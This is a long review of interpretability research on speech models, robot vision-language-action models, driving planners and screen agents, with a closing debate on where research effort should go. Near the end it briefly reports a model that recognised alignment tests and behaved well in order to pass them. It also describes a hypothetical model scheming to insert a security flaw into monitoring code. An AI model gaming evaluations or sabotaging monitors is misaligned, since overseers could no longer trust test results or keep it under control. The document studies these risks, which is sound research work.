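Findings about where one speech model encodes sounds and words may not hold for another. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) covered 11 models and found that the layers encoding this information depended on the training objective. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, information about speech sounds peaks at an intermediate layer, while information about words keeps increasing to the deepest layer. These results come from measuring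 activations, not from changing them.

The most relevant probing result for the sarcastic caller concerns pitch. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, from scratch and probed all 12 layers during training. In the finished models, probes at every layer could classify a speaker's pitch as high or low for that person, with F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.86 (1 is perfect). The models took much longer to learn to distinguish speech sounds. The best layer's score on that task rose from 0.18 after 100 training steps to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 after 650,000. Because the study used only probes, it shows that information about pitch is available to later stages, but not that they would use it.

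### Long recordings, unnamed features and mixed signals

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 produce a vector every 20 milliseconds, so a one-minute call becomes 3,000 vectors. A transcript of the same minute might have 150 words. The length makes experiments slower and activation patching awkward, because people never say a sentence twice with exactly the same timing. The fortieth vector may fall in the middle of "great" in one recording and in the pause after it in another.

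Researchers can avoid this problem by patching only at the position where the model starts its answer. *Represented but Ignored* swapped activations there between paired recordings with matched wording. This makes the recordings comparable, but it can't show which moment of the speech mattered.

Audio features are also hard to name. *AudioSAE* used an automatic captioning model, which produced sensible names such as "birds chirping" but described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids captions by relating features to pitch, loudness and timbre. In *AR&D* (2026), Faisal, Ta and colleagues used captions to name features in audio-language models, then checked the names with human raters and by steering the models, an intervention that tests more than whether a caption is plausible.

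The hardest problem may be that the same fraction of a second carries the word, the speaker's identity and the emotion. In the AudioSAE study, researchers had to delete 1,152 of 6,144 features, or 19%, to remove nearly all information about the spoken letter "A". Removing accent took about 2,000. AudioSAE cites work on text models in which deleting tens of features removed concepts such as gender or occupation. The researchers used classifiers to measure how the audio deletions changed the activations, so the result concerns where information is stored, not what Whisper would have transcribed.

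*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) reports the same mixing in Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a language model. Erasing the directions that predicted pitch and loudness also made the words harder to recover. The same erasure had almost no effect on word recovery in another model, Ultravox, so the degree of mixing depends on the model's design.

### Words that nobody spoke

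Whisper sometimes transcribes traffic noise or silence as fluent sentences, and it can get stuck repeating text (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). A likely cause is that some of the noise and music in its training data, 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, was paired with unrelated text.

Whisper's activations contain the information needed to avoid many of these errors. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on 800 clips, half of them speech and half other sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes told the two groups apart perfectly from layers 10 to 28 of the decoder, the part that writes the text. But probes can't show why Whisper still transcribed the other sounds as words.

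Experiments that change the model get closer to an explanation. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) turned off the 20 self-attention heads in Whisper's decoder one at a time. Whisper invented speech less often when any of eight heads was off, and more often when any of the other 12 was. Turning off one of the eight reduced the rate by over 30%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues intervened in the encoder instead. They used a classifier to find sparse autoencoder features associated with invented speech, then pushed those features in the opposite direction. The table gives their comparison for Whisper large-v3 on recordings of city sounds, along with word error rates on two sets of real speech.

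| Change to the model | City sounds treated as speech | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Turn off selected decoder heads | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Retrain those heads | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Steer raw encoder activations | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Steer sparse features in one layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Steer sparse features in two layers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 7.6% |

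Changing either the encoder or the decoder works, so the problem isn't confined to the decoder, which writes the text. Retraining the heads gave the best result on the city sounds and barely worsened results on real speech. But in Chinese, the two-layer version of steering raised character errors on one test set from 9% to 60%. The autoencoder's training data probably included no Chinese speech, and inserting it without steering roughly doubled the errors.

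Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as invented speech if it passed Whisper's own filter, which uses two of the model's confidence scores. Steering could lower the measured rate of invented speech by changing those scores, even if the decoder still produced the same words. The earlier AudioSAE experiment used only one of the scores. In that experiment, steering reduced false detections from 37% to 11% of non-speech clips, while word errors on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength nearly eliminated false detections but raised word errors to 98%.

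Glazer and colleagues traced the repeated text to a much smaller part of Whisper. They took 102 recordings that tended to cause repetition and replaced some of the decoder's activations with ones from ordinary recordings. Doing this in one layer's cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Targeting a single attention head, one of 640, in a different layer reduced repetition by 78%.

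Some errors begin before the decoder writes anything. The same researchers made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounded like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Replacing parts of the encoder's activations with ones from white noise corrected 85% of Whisper's errors and 68% of Qwen2-Audio's. The encoder itself seems to be biased towards expected words, although people often assume that it only registers sound.

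This is good evidence that the encoder contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that they arise entirely there, because changes to the decoder also fixed 82% of Whisper's mistakes. The researchers tried changing many components and appear to have counted a recording as fixed if any of the changes worked. White noise may also make patching results misleading, as noise can with images.

### Tone that doesn't affect the answer

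The study closest to the sarcastic "great" is *Represented but Ignored*, which tested four audio-language models on recordings where the words stayed the same and the tone changed. In one task, the models had to tell a question from a statement by intonation. The researchers compared accuracy on the questions in three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written description of the tone. They then calculated

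recovery = (recording − transcript) / (described tone − transcript).

If a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the recording and 80% with the description, the recording adds 20 percentage points and the description adds 60, so recovery is 20/60, or 33%. In the actual test, three models recovered 30% to 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing and called every recording a statement, even though a probe on its late layers could separate questions from statements perfectly.

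The researchers tested this explanation by changing the models' activations. For one set of recordings, swapping late-layer activations between matched clips moved the answers in the predicted direction in every reported emotion test. Adding a direction for anger to Qwen2.5-Omni raised the share of angry clips it recognised from 37% to 100%. However, strong versions of this edit also made the model give the new answer for some clips with the opposite tone, so the edit biases the model towards an answer rather than improving its judgement. Underuse of tone was the main problem in seven of the 11 usable combinations of model and recordings. The study didn't test sarcasm or models that answer in speech.

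Chen and colleagues used patching to find where sound starts to influence the answer. They replaced each recording with silence, then restored the original activations at the text positions, one layer at a time. In DeSTA models, the influence built up gradually until about layer 15. In Qwen models it appeared abruptly in the last third of the layers, and in Voxtral it appeared early. The position just before the answer mattered most in all these models, as other researchers had found in vision-language models. Silence removes the words and the speaker's voice as well as the emotion, so this comparison is less precise than one between matched recordings.

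Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Who Wins the Conflict?* that the findings about pictures and text also extend to speech. They looked for the components that Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox use to process spoken and written versions of a fact. Swapping the components that process the recording or passage ruined performance, but swapping those that process the question and answer had little effect. Nikankin and colleagues reported the same pattern for pictures.

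Cho and colleagues then gave the models contradictory speech and text, such as a recording that says someone married three times and a passage that says twice. Ultravox's answers followed the text more often whichever came first, while Qwen2-Audio's did so mainly when the text came last. Disabling the text components raised the share of Ultravox's answers that followed the speech on number questions from 18% to 95%, so the model had retained the spoken information. The researchers conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. But with only two possible answers, disabling the text would have a similar effect if the text had simply carried more weight. Copying late audio activations into earlier layers, a method that also helped with pictures, raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 35% to 46% on average.

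### When a transcript is enough

The argument that audio needs little attention is strongest for tasks where the words contain everything that matters. Billa expresses this as the extra information in the audio:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

Here Y is the correct label, and the two terms measure how much the audio A and the transcript T reveal about it. If half the callers who say "great" are sarcastic and their tone always reveals the sarcasm, the audio provides one bit and the transcript none, a difference of one bit. For a caller asking about opening hours, the difference is close to zero.

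To test whether single models behave like chains, Billa paired each of three open models with a chain of Whisper and the same language model. On sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox and its chain had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and most of these shared errors occurred despite a correct transcription. Studying the text model could explain those errors. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its chain, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on three tasks that need only words.

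Billa also tested whether the models depend on text internally. Erasing text-related directions from nine layers reduced Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 83% to zero, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 79%. The drop to zero may overstate the model's dependence on text. Guessing would score 25%, and the erasure continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have stopped the model from writing a valid answer at all.

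Sarcasm and emotion are harder for both designs. The table shows accuracy on clips from television programmes.

| System | Sarcasm (two options) | Emotion (seven options) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| Ultravox | 57.7% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.8% | 43.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 61.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.1% | 51.9% |

Only Gemini clearly beat the chain on sarcasm, and its lead may come from understanding the words better. Billa couldn't rule this out because Gemini's language model is closed, so he couldn't build a chain around it. These models are all old now, and newer voice models may use tone better.

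Evidence about current products gives the argument some support. OpenAI documents chains as one way to build voice agents, and both voice teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed appear to use them. Neither source shows what share of calls goes through a chain. Billa says that current speech models are expensive chains "in most deployed use cases", but bases this on benchmark performance, not a survey of products.

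Even if every product used a chain, research on text models would miss errors in the transcript. In one of Billa's examples, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue that a question was about Canada. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives other cases in which a misheard word led a chain to the wrong decision. Single models also make mistakes with words. In the same study, one turned a request for rap music into a request for rock, although the recogniser had transcribed "rap" correctly. In Billa's tests with background chatter as loud as the speaker, the single models lost more accuracy than the chain on sentiment and commonsense questions.

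The argument therefore supports using text research to study the part of a chain that makes decisions, but it doesn't justify neglecting the recogniser. To find out which part to examine, a company could correct the transcript of a failed call and run the text model again. If the decision changes, the recogniser caused the failure. If the agent still closes the sarcastic caller's complaint, the company could add a note about the caller's tone and rerun the model to see whether that changes the decision.

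## Interpreting models that control screens and robots

Some speech models represent a caller's tone but hardly use it in their answers, and robot models can treat instructions similarly. In a simulator, Grant and two co-authors told the robot model π0.5 not to do a task, but it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### From a camera image to a movement

Developers build most vision-language-action models by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it further on robot recordings, each paired with an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket". When the robot runs, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and often the position of the arm. Its language-model core processes the image tokens and the words together, and an action decoder turns the resulting activations into movement.

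The simplest decoder reuses the model's vocabulary. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights, divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps, each with its own token. One action takes seven tokens, three for travel, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model generates them one at a time, as it would words.

Other models, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, have a separate network called an action expert that outputs continuous values. Developers train it by flow matching. They take a demonstrated movement x₁ and some random noise x₀, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

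xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change that leads from the noise to the demonstration. If the demonstrated movement is 6 mm to the right and the noise is 2 mm to the left, the correct prediction is 8 mm to the right. At run time there is no demonstration, so the expert starts from fresh noise and uses its predictions to move toward an action in small steps. With ten steps and perfect predictions, each step in this example would add 0.8 mm. π0.5 does this for 50 future actions at once.

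The expert gets all its information about the picture and the words from the core (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). In π0.5, the expert and the core share attention throughout their layers. In GR00T N1.7, half of the expert's 32 layers read from the core, and by default only every fourth layer reads the words.

### Why the next word doesn't explain a movement

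The logit lens, a standard tool for interpreting text models, converts activations from a model's intermediate layers into a prediction of the next token. It works because those activations already resemble next-token predictions, according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026). For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a researcher might see "Rome" become the top prediction several layers before the final one.

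On OpenVLA, the same readout might give an action token that means "2 mm to the left", which doesn't explain why the arm is moving. The arm could be moving left to reach the soup or to avoid a bottle, or because arms in the training recordings usually moved left at that point. The same movement could also take the gripper towards a cup or away from it, depending on where the arm is. In models with a continuous action expert, that component has no vocabulary to read out.

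Clicks have the same problem when a screen agent writes their coordinates as text. *GUI-Actor* (2025) gives the example of a click at x = 0.123 and y = 0.234, which the model writes as several tokens. A logit lens might show "1" becoming a likely next token, but not that the click's target is the "Submit" button.

### Turning up "slow" and "low"

Robot models do contain words, however. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues applied a similar readout to the models' weights. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is, and the researchers converted these vectors into tokens. One vector in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, gave "tough", "strength" and "toughest". One in OpenVLA gave "up" next to an action token. Themes like these were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language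 model it was built on, although robot training rewards a model only for producing actions.

To test whether these neurons affect movement, the researchers held small groups of them at a fixed value while the robot worked. They first tested OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with ten runs of each task per setting. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones. Reported effect sizes ranged from about −0.09 (practically nothing) to 1.42 (large). Neurons for "up" in the second half of the model's layers raised the gripper much more than those in the first half, which barely raised it.

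They then tried π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, on a real UR5 arm. They trained it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at three different heights, all with the same instruction. Turning up six vectors for "low" gave the lowest paths over ten runs, while "high" gave about the same height as the unmodified model. Similarly, turning up vectors for "slow" slowed the arm, but "fast" did not speed it up. Random vectors had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than turning up the vectors.

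The height result is good evidence that a feature named after a word can change what a real robot does. The speed result is weaker, because the robot carried out only the unaltered model's actions. The researchers recorded what the altered model would have done at each moment, so the arm never slowed down, and the test couldn't show whether it would still have delivered the toy. They also chose some of the "slow" vectors because their top tokens included "safe", so the effect may not come from slowness alone.

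Timing also matters, because a feature that helps an arm reach for a cup may be harmful when the arm should let go. *SteerAct* (2026) therefore tracks how each feature changes during a task and compares this history with those of successful and failed runs to determine whether to intervene and how strongly.

### When the scene decides

Grant's team worked on a much larger scale, with over 420,000 simulated runs of five vision-language-action models and a control model that takes no instructions. In one experiment, they replaced the instruction with an empty string. The table shows how often the models completed two kinds of LIBERO task: object tasks, where the scene gives strong clues about what to do, and goal tasks, where one scene allows many different goals.

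| Model | Object tasks: with instruction | Object tasks: without | Goal tasks: with instruction | Goal tasks: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | not given | not given |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, hardly needed the instruction when the scene made the task clear. All four models tested on the goal tasks needed the instruction for them, so they use language. But π0.5 seems to use it crudely. It carried out tasks it had been told not to do, and it ended up in much the same place when the team changed the object's name but not the scene.

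Grant argues that when a model fails to follow an instruction, it has represented the instruction but not acted on it, rather than losing it while processing the input. As evidence, a probe identified with over 99% accuracy which category of prompt a model had received. If the late layers still encode the words, the failure must occur afterwards, in the part that generates the movement.

The probe doesn't establish that the model linked the words in a prompt to the right object. The team's prompts included correct instructions, empty ones and ones with "don't", and a probe could distinguish these without any such link. When the team probed π0.5 for the goal itself, accuracy peaked at 76% in the language-model core and 66% in the action expert. Grant also cites Huang and co-authors (2026), who saw a π0.5 fail on a real robot when objects moved and attributed the failure to changes in its visual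 encoder. A probe for the prompt can't rule out this kind of failure, since a model could encode "soup" correctly and still get the soup's location wrong.

In a more convincing experiment, the team replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. It completed the task in 113 runs when they added a single direction representing the goal to an early layer of the core, and in six when they added a random direction of the same size. Similar edits worked on three other models but not on OpenVLA-OFT. So the core of most of these models holds the goal in a form that the rest of the model can act on, at least for tasks it has already learned.

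*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of unused information. Steering activations towards those from successful runs made three robot models succeed more often. But in a text-only study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), steering and similar methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

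### Replaying one task inside another

Grant's team applied activation patching throughout a whole task. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them into its action expert while the model was given a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. The figure was 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52% for SmolVLA, but it depends on the measure used. GR00T's figure falls to 7% when the comparison is based on the gripper's velocity.

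The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using one task with a soft toy and another with blocks. Inserted activations made the arm do the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never did the recorded task without them. When the team then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

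Grant concludes that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates instead of to objects. But the team inserted the activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers. In a simulated check, doing this with the original starting noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. The method is therefore close to replaying the arm's recorded movements, which would return it to the old position regardless of what the model had represented. Also, when the team did not change the activations, the real robot reached for the moved object.

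Ordinary failures are better evidence for the claim. On a benchmark that moves objects around, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. In one simulated task, it failed on 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded on 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of them and 20 of the 25 on the other. These results don't depend on inserting anything into the model, but they also don't show which part of the model caused the failures.

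### Small errors and long tasks

Explanations also need to be judged differently when a model acts. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the model's activations. Grant's team put the rebuilt activations back into the robot models and let them continue the task. In π0.5's expert, each of the 50 upcoming actions has its own position. When the autoencoder rebuilt each position separately, average success fell from 90% to 81%. When it used one average for all 50, success fell to 3%, even though it captured over 95% of the variation by the usual measure. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

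This doesn't hold for every model. Averaging was just as damaging to OpenVLA-OFT but made no difference to SmolVLA. The results for X-VLA and GR00T conflict. Both kept about 80% success in the main comparison, but only 2% to 3% in a smaller check that also replaced the activations with the averaged version. In that check, success recovered to at least 73% in X-VLA, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT when the team kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit. They didn't try this on π0.5, so part of its collapse could come from how they inserted the averaged activations.

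Activation errors do even more damage in models that output tokens. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last reduced success to zero, even though the autoencoder captured 87% to 96% of the variation. A slightly wrong activation can make the model choose the neighbouring step for one token, and that mistake then affects the remaining tokens of the action. With continuous outputs, a small activation error can change the movement only slightly.

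Errors also build up from one decision to the next. If a task takes 100 decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining it, the robot succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent, because a bad movement changes the next camera image and may leave the robot in a position its training never covered. When Grant's team removed features from GR00T only during the early part of a task, success fell from 100% to 70%, about as much as when they were removed throughout. When the team removed them only in the middle or near the end, success fell to 86%. An explanation of only the final, visibly wrong movement may therefore miss earlier errors that led to it.

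Findings can also fail to carry over from one robot and its surroundings to another, let alone from text to robots. An autoencoder trained on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO captured 99% of their variation at the first layer. On activations from the same family of model controlling a different simulated arm, it captured 34%, and deeper in the model it captured nothing useful.

### Changing one word of the instruction

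Wulff and Cangelosi looked more closely at where instructions affect the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 the same images with altered instructions. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms ("apple" became "fruit"), reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then measured how much less closely the predicted actions matched the recorded ones, and which layers were responsible. They didn't run the predicted actions on a robot or in simulation.

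Testing every layer by activation patching would have been slow, so they first estimated each layer's effect from

(a_clean − a_altered) · g.

Here a_clean and a_altered are the activations with the original and altered instruction, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly with the activation, so the researchers checked some layers with real patching. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5.

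In GR00T, reversing a direction had the largest effect, mainly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, which is odd because a synonym leaves the task unchanged and an absent object makes it impossible. Directions also had the largest estimated effect in π0.5, but real patching gave an effect with the opposite sign, so the GR00T result is more reliable.

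Reversing a direction word hardly changed the overall pattern of GR00T's activations but changed the action a lot. The researchers suggest that "left" and "right" have very similar representations because they appear in similar contexts. A researcher who looked only for large changes in activations would miss a change in wording that sends the arm the wrong way.

These results don't show that the model understood the altered instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original recording, so a model that correctly went right when told "right" would score as badly as one that became confused. To tell the two apart, someone would have to let the robot act and see which plate it reached for.

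Grant's team found that π0.5 often completes a task regardless of the instruction, while Wulff and Cangelosi found that changing the wording still has some effect inside the model. These findings are fairly compatible, because a model can adjust its movement slightly in response to a word and still pick up the same object.

### Driving models

Two 2026 studies applied sparse autoencoders to driving models that plan a path directly from sensor data, and each describes itself as the first of its kind.

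*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner the researchers built without a language model. It uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route to propose several paths, then picks the best-scoring one. The researchers trained it on 250,000 examples from a public Waymo dataset, then trained autoencoders on its internal summary of the situation. The autoencoders' features formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow or stopped driving and fast driving. Together the groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy.

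That accuracy isn't surprising, because the route is one of the planner's inputs and is part of the summary from the start. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and the image in combination with the route or the car's motion accounted for a further 18.5%. Some features changed when the researchers edited a traffic light or a stop sign in the picture. Turning individual features up or down predictably changed the planned path's curvature and braking. A small add-on that used the features also reduced the error in choosing between paths by 3.4%.

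In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) searched existing driving models for features linked to mistakes. Suppressing those features improved the models' scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is closer to what a car company would need, because it connects a feature to a kind of error and then reduces the error. Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier, so industry has at least some interest.

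Gagvani and colleagues evaluated their planner on recorded drives. If the planner brakes half a second late in such a test, the next image still comes from the original, well-driven car. On a road, braking late would change the next image. A third study, *What Do They See?* (2026), is about vision-language-action models for driving.

### Screen agents

There seems to be almost no comparable research on agents that operate screens. Four searches of a large preprint server for work on attention, activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders in these agents found no study that traced or altered an agent's internal features. The searches would have missed studies that used other terms or that companies kept private. Research on vision-language models in general applies to some extent, but the models in that research were answering questions rather than choosing where to click.

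The closest result comes from *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025), which reports "a clear gap between latent spatial localization and explicit coordinate prediction". Vision-language models that could locate an item on a screen did much worse when they had to write out its coordinates. This resembles a robot model that represents its goal but reaches for the wrong place, although nobody has traced where in a screen agent the position gets lost.

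Other researchers study the agents' behavior without examining their internals. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tests which input agents follow when a screenshot and the page's underlying structure conflict, for example when a button reads "Reservations" in one and "Budget Truck" in the other.

Like robots, screen agents can rely too much on what they see. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) found that when the right target was hidden, for instance further down a scrollable list, agents often clicked a visible but wrong one instead of looking for the right one. Marking the parts of the screen that scroll increased the rate of completed tasks by 27.6%. This improvement doesn't show whether the agents had failed to represent the possibility of scrolling or had represented it and clicked anyway.

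A single click is hard to interpret partly because it combines several decisions. *Tactile* (2026) lists three: which object to use, what to do to it, and what would confirm that it worked. The agent also depends on software outside the model, as *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes. If a page is still loading when the click arrives, the click may fail even if the model chose the right button. A researcher would need to rule that out before searching the activations for a cause.

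An agent's design could make it easier to interpret. GUI-Actor uses a special action token that attends to the screenshot patches containing the target, instead of writing coordinates. A researcher can read the target from those attention scores, then move the button in the screenshot and check whether the scores move with it.

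## Deciding whether to move research effort

Researchers have done very little interpretability work on agents that operate screens, but that alone doesn't justify starting. A researcher who moves to screen agents gives up time on text models, so the move makes sense only if the new work would do more good. Some researchers would keep the focus on text, some would move effort to images, sound and movement, and others think research shouldn't be planned around modality.

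### The case for staying with text

The argument for focusing on text is that software agents make their decisions in a language model, that the most serious harms people fear come from systems that reason, and that methods mature fastest on text. Few researchers defend this focus explicitly. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind come close in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and a companion post, both from December 2025. Nearly all the work they recommend is on language models, though their argument isn't about modality.

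The premise that agents' decisions are made in the language model is mostly right. A screen agent's click and a chained voice agent's refund both come from a language model, and its later layers do similar work for questions about pictures and questions about text. But a model can lose evidence before those layers, as when Gemma-3-4B was given a picture of a hand with six fingers and favoured "five". The premise is therefore a good reason to study the language model, but a weaker reason to study it only on text.

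The premise about harm rests on cases like one in the companion post, where Google DeepMind imagines an advanced model introducing a security flaw into monitoring code. The model's developers would need to know whether it was confused or scheming (deliberately working against them), because the two call for very different responses. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI was advancing so quickly that interpretability research had to move fast to matter in time.

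Interpretability has an advantage on reasoning models that it may lack on many image models, because it can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody seems to have reported the same behaviour in a tumour detector. This advantage is a reason to study reasoning models, although people so far only fear harm from them, whereas cars and wrongful arrests have already hurt people.

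Text methods are also more mature, but mainly for simple tasks. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed and tested most of these methods on language models, and have since adapted some to other kinds of model with varying success. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many mechanistic studies look at how a model predicts a single token, while people use models to produce long answers. Google DeepMind's team says most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of reasoning, and calls research on the internals of reasoning models "extremely neglected".

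Researchers persuaded by the safety argument might do more good by staying with text but switching from sparse autoencoders on small models to studying long chains of reasoning. One drawback of text is that the field is mature, so researchers have probably already made many of the easy discoveries.

### The case for moving

Sonia Joseph, who built the Prisma toolkit for vision models, clearly advocates moving research effort. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, she described herself as "pretty bearish" on giving language models priority over other modalities. The organisers of the CVPR workshop on vision made a similar case on their Manifund page. They mentioned healthcare, driving and security, and said vision was becoming an integral part of many products.

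The premise that use of agents that handle more than text is spreading holds up well, since downloads of computer-use tools and Waymo's fleet have both grown quickly. But wider use justifies separate research only to the extent that findings from text don't carry over to these agents.

The premise that methods lag is also well supported. In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi knew of no earlier study that had systematically examined what happens inside robot models when their instructions are altered. Grant describes two related studies of robot models, neither of which covered more than two models or intervened on the task. In medicine, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used any explainability method. Most of those relied on Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map.

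A lag in interpretability research leaves room for progress, but that progress may not be worth much. For example, if a hospital can find out whether a tumour detector works by tracking patients' outcomes, understanding the detector's neurons better may make no difference.

The strongest premise is that physical harm is hard to undo. This makes preventing it more valuable, but doesn't show that interpretability is the best way to do so.

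### When testing would do more

Physical harm is often easier to count than the harms people fear from reasoning systems. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) argues, using drug trials as its model, that rigorous validation is far more useful to users than explanations. Patients accept some drugs that nobody can explain because trials have shown that they help and researchers keep monitoring them after release. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) attributes a similar view to London, who warned that requiring explanations could delay useful systems.

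Driverless taxis are the best example of this approach. Waymo keeps updating its crash comparison with human drivers, which doesn't require examining activations. Quartz reports that through March 2026, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

Mileage is much less informative about the rarest harms. If a car drives n miles without a death, we can be about 95% confident that its death rate is below 3/n. To show that a new system is safer than human drivers with 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, its cars would have to drive about

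3 ÷ (1.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 270 million miles

without a single death. That is roughly the total distance Waymo reported through June 2026. If the company changes the driving model along the way, some of those miles describe a system that is no longer on the road.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* warns of another problem that accuracy may not reveal, which is that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. Suppose a hospital usually uses one scanner for its sicker patients, and a model learns to predict illness from that scanner's noise. The model will score well until the hospital replaces the scanner. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that clinical validation alone can't keep people in control of these systems, and that explainability is the main tool for doing so.

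However, explanations protect patients only if someone can use them. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions and may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

The case for validation rests partly on testing that hasn't been done. Lunde found that researchers have tested hardly any AI medical devices on patient outcomes. A hospital with money for one study of an AI that reads scans should probably measure patient outcomes first. For driverless taxis, where the injury data are already good, interpretability could help more with rare failures and with checking updates. Robots and screen agents have no comparable public record, so better testing and interpretability would both fill a gap.

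### The case for ignoring modality

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations "rarely influence" how people work. In their count of conference papers, 77% proposed new methods and only 11% included user studies. Of the 34 people they surveyed, 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 15 didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. If people ignore explanations of both text and images, moving researchers from one to the other won't help those people.

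In the same survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had been at least moderately helpful, which gives some reason for doubt. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. They also exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, so their criticism applies more to a saliency map for radiologists than to a study of induction heads.

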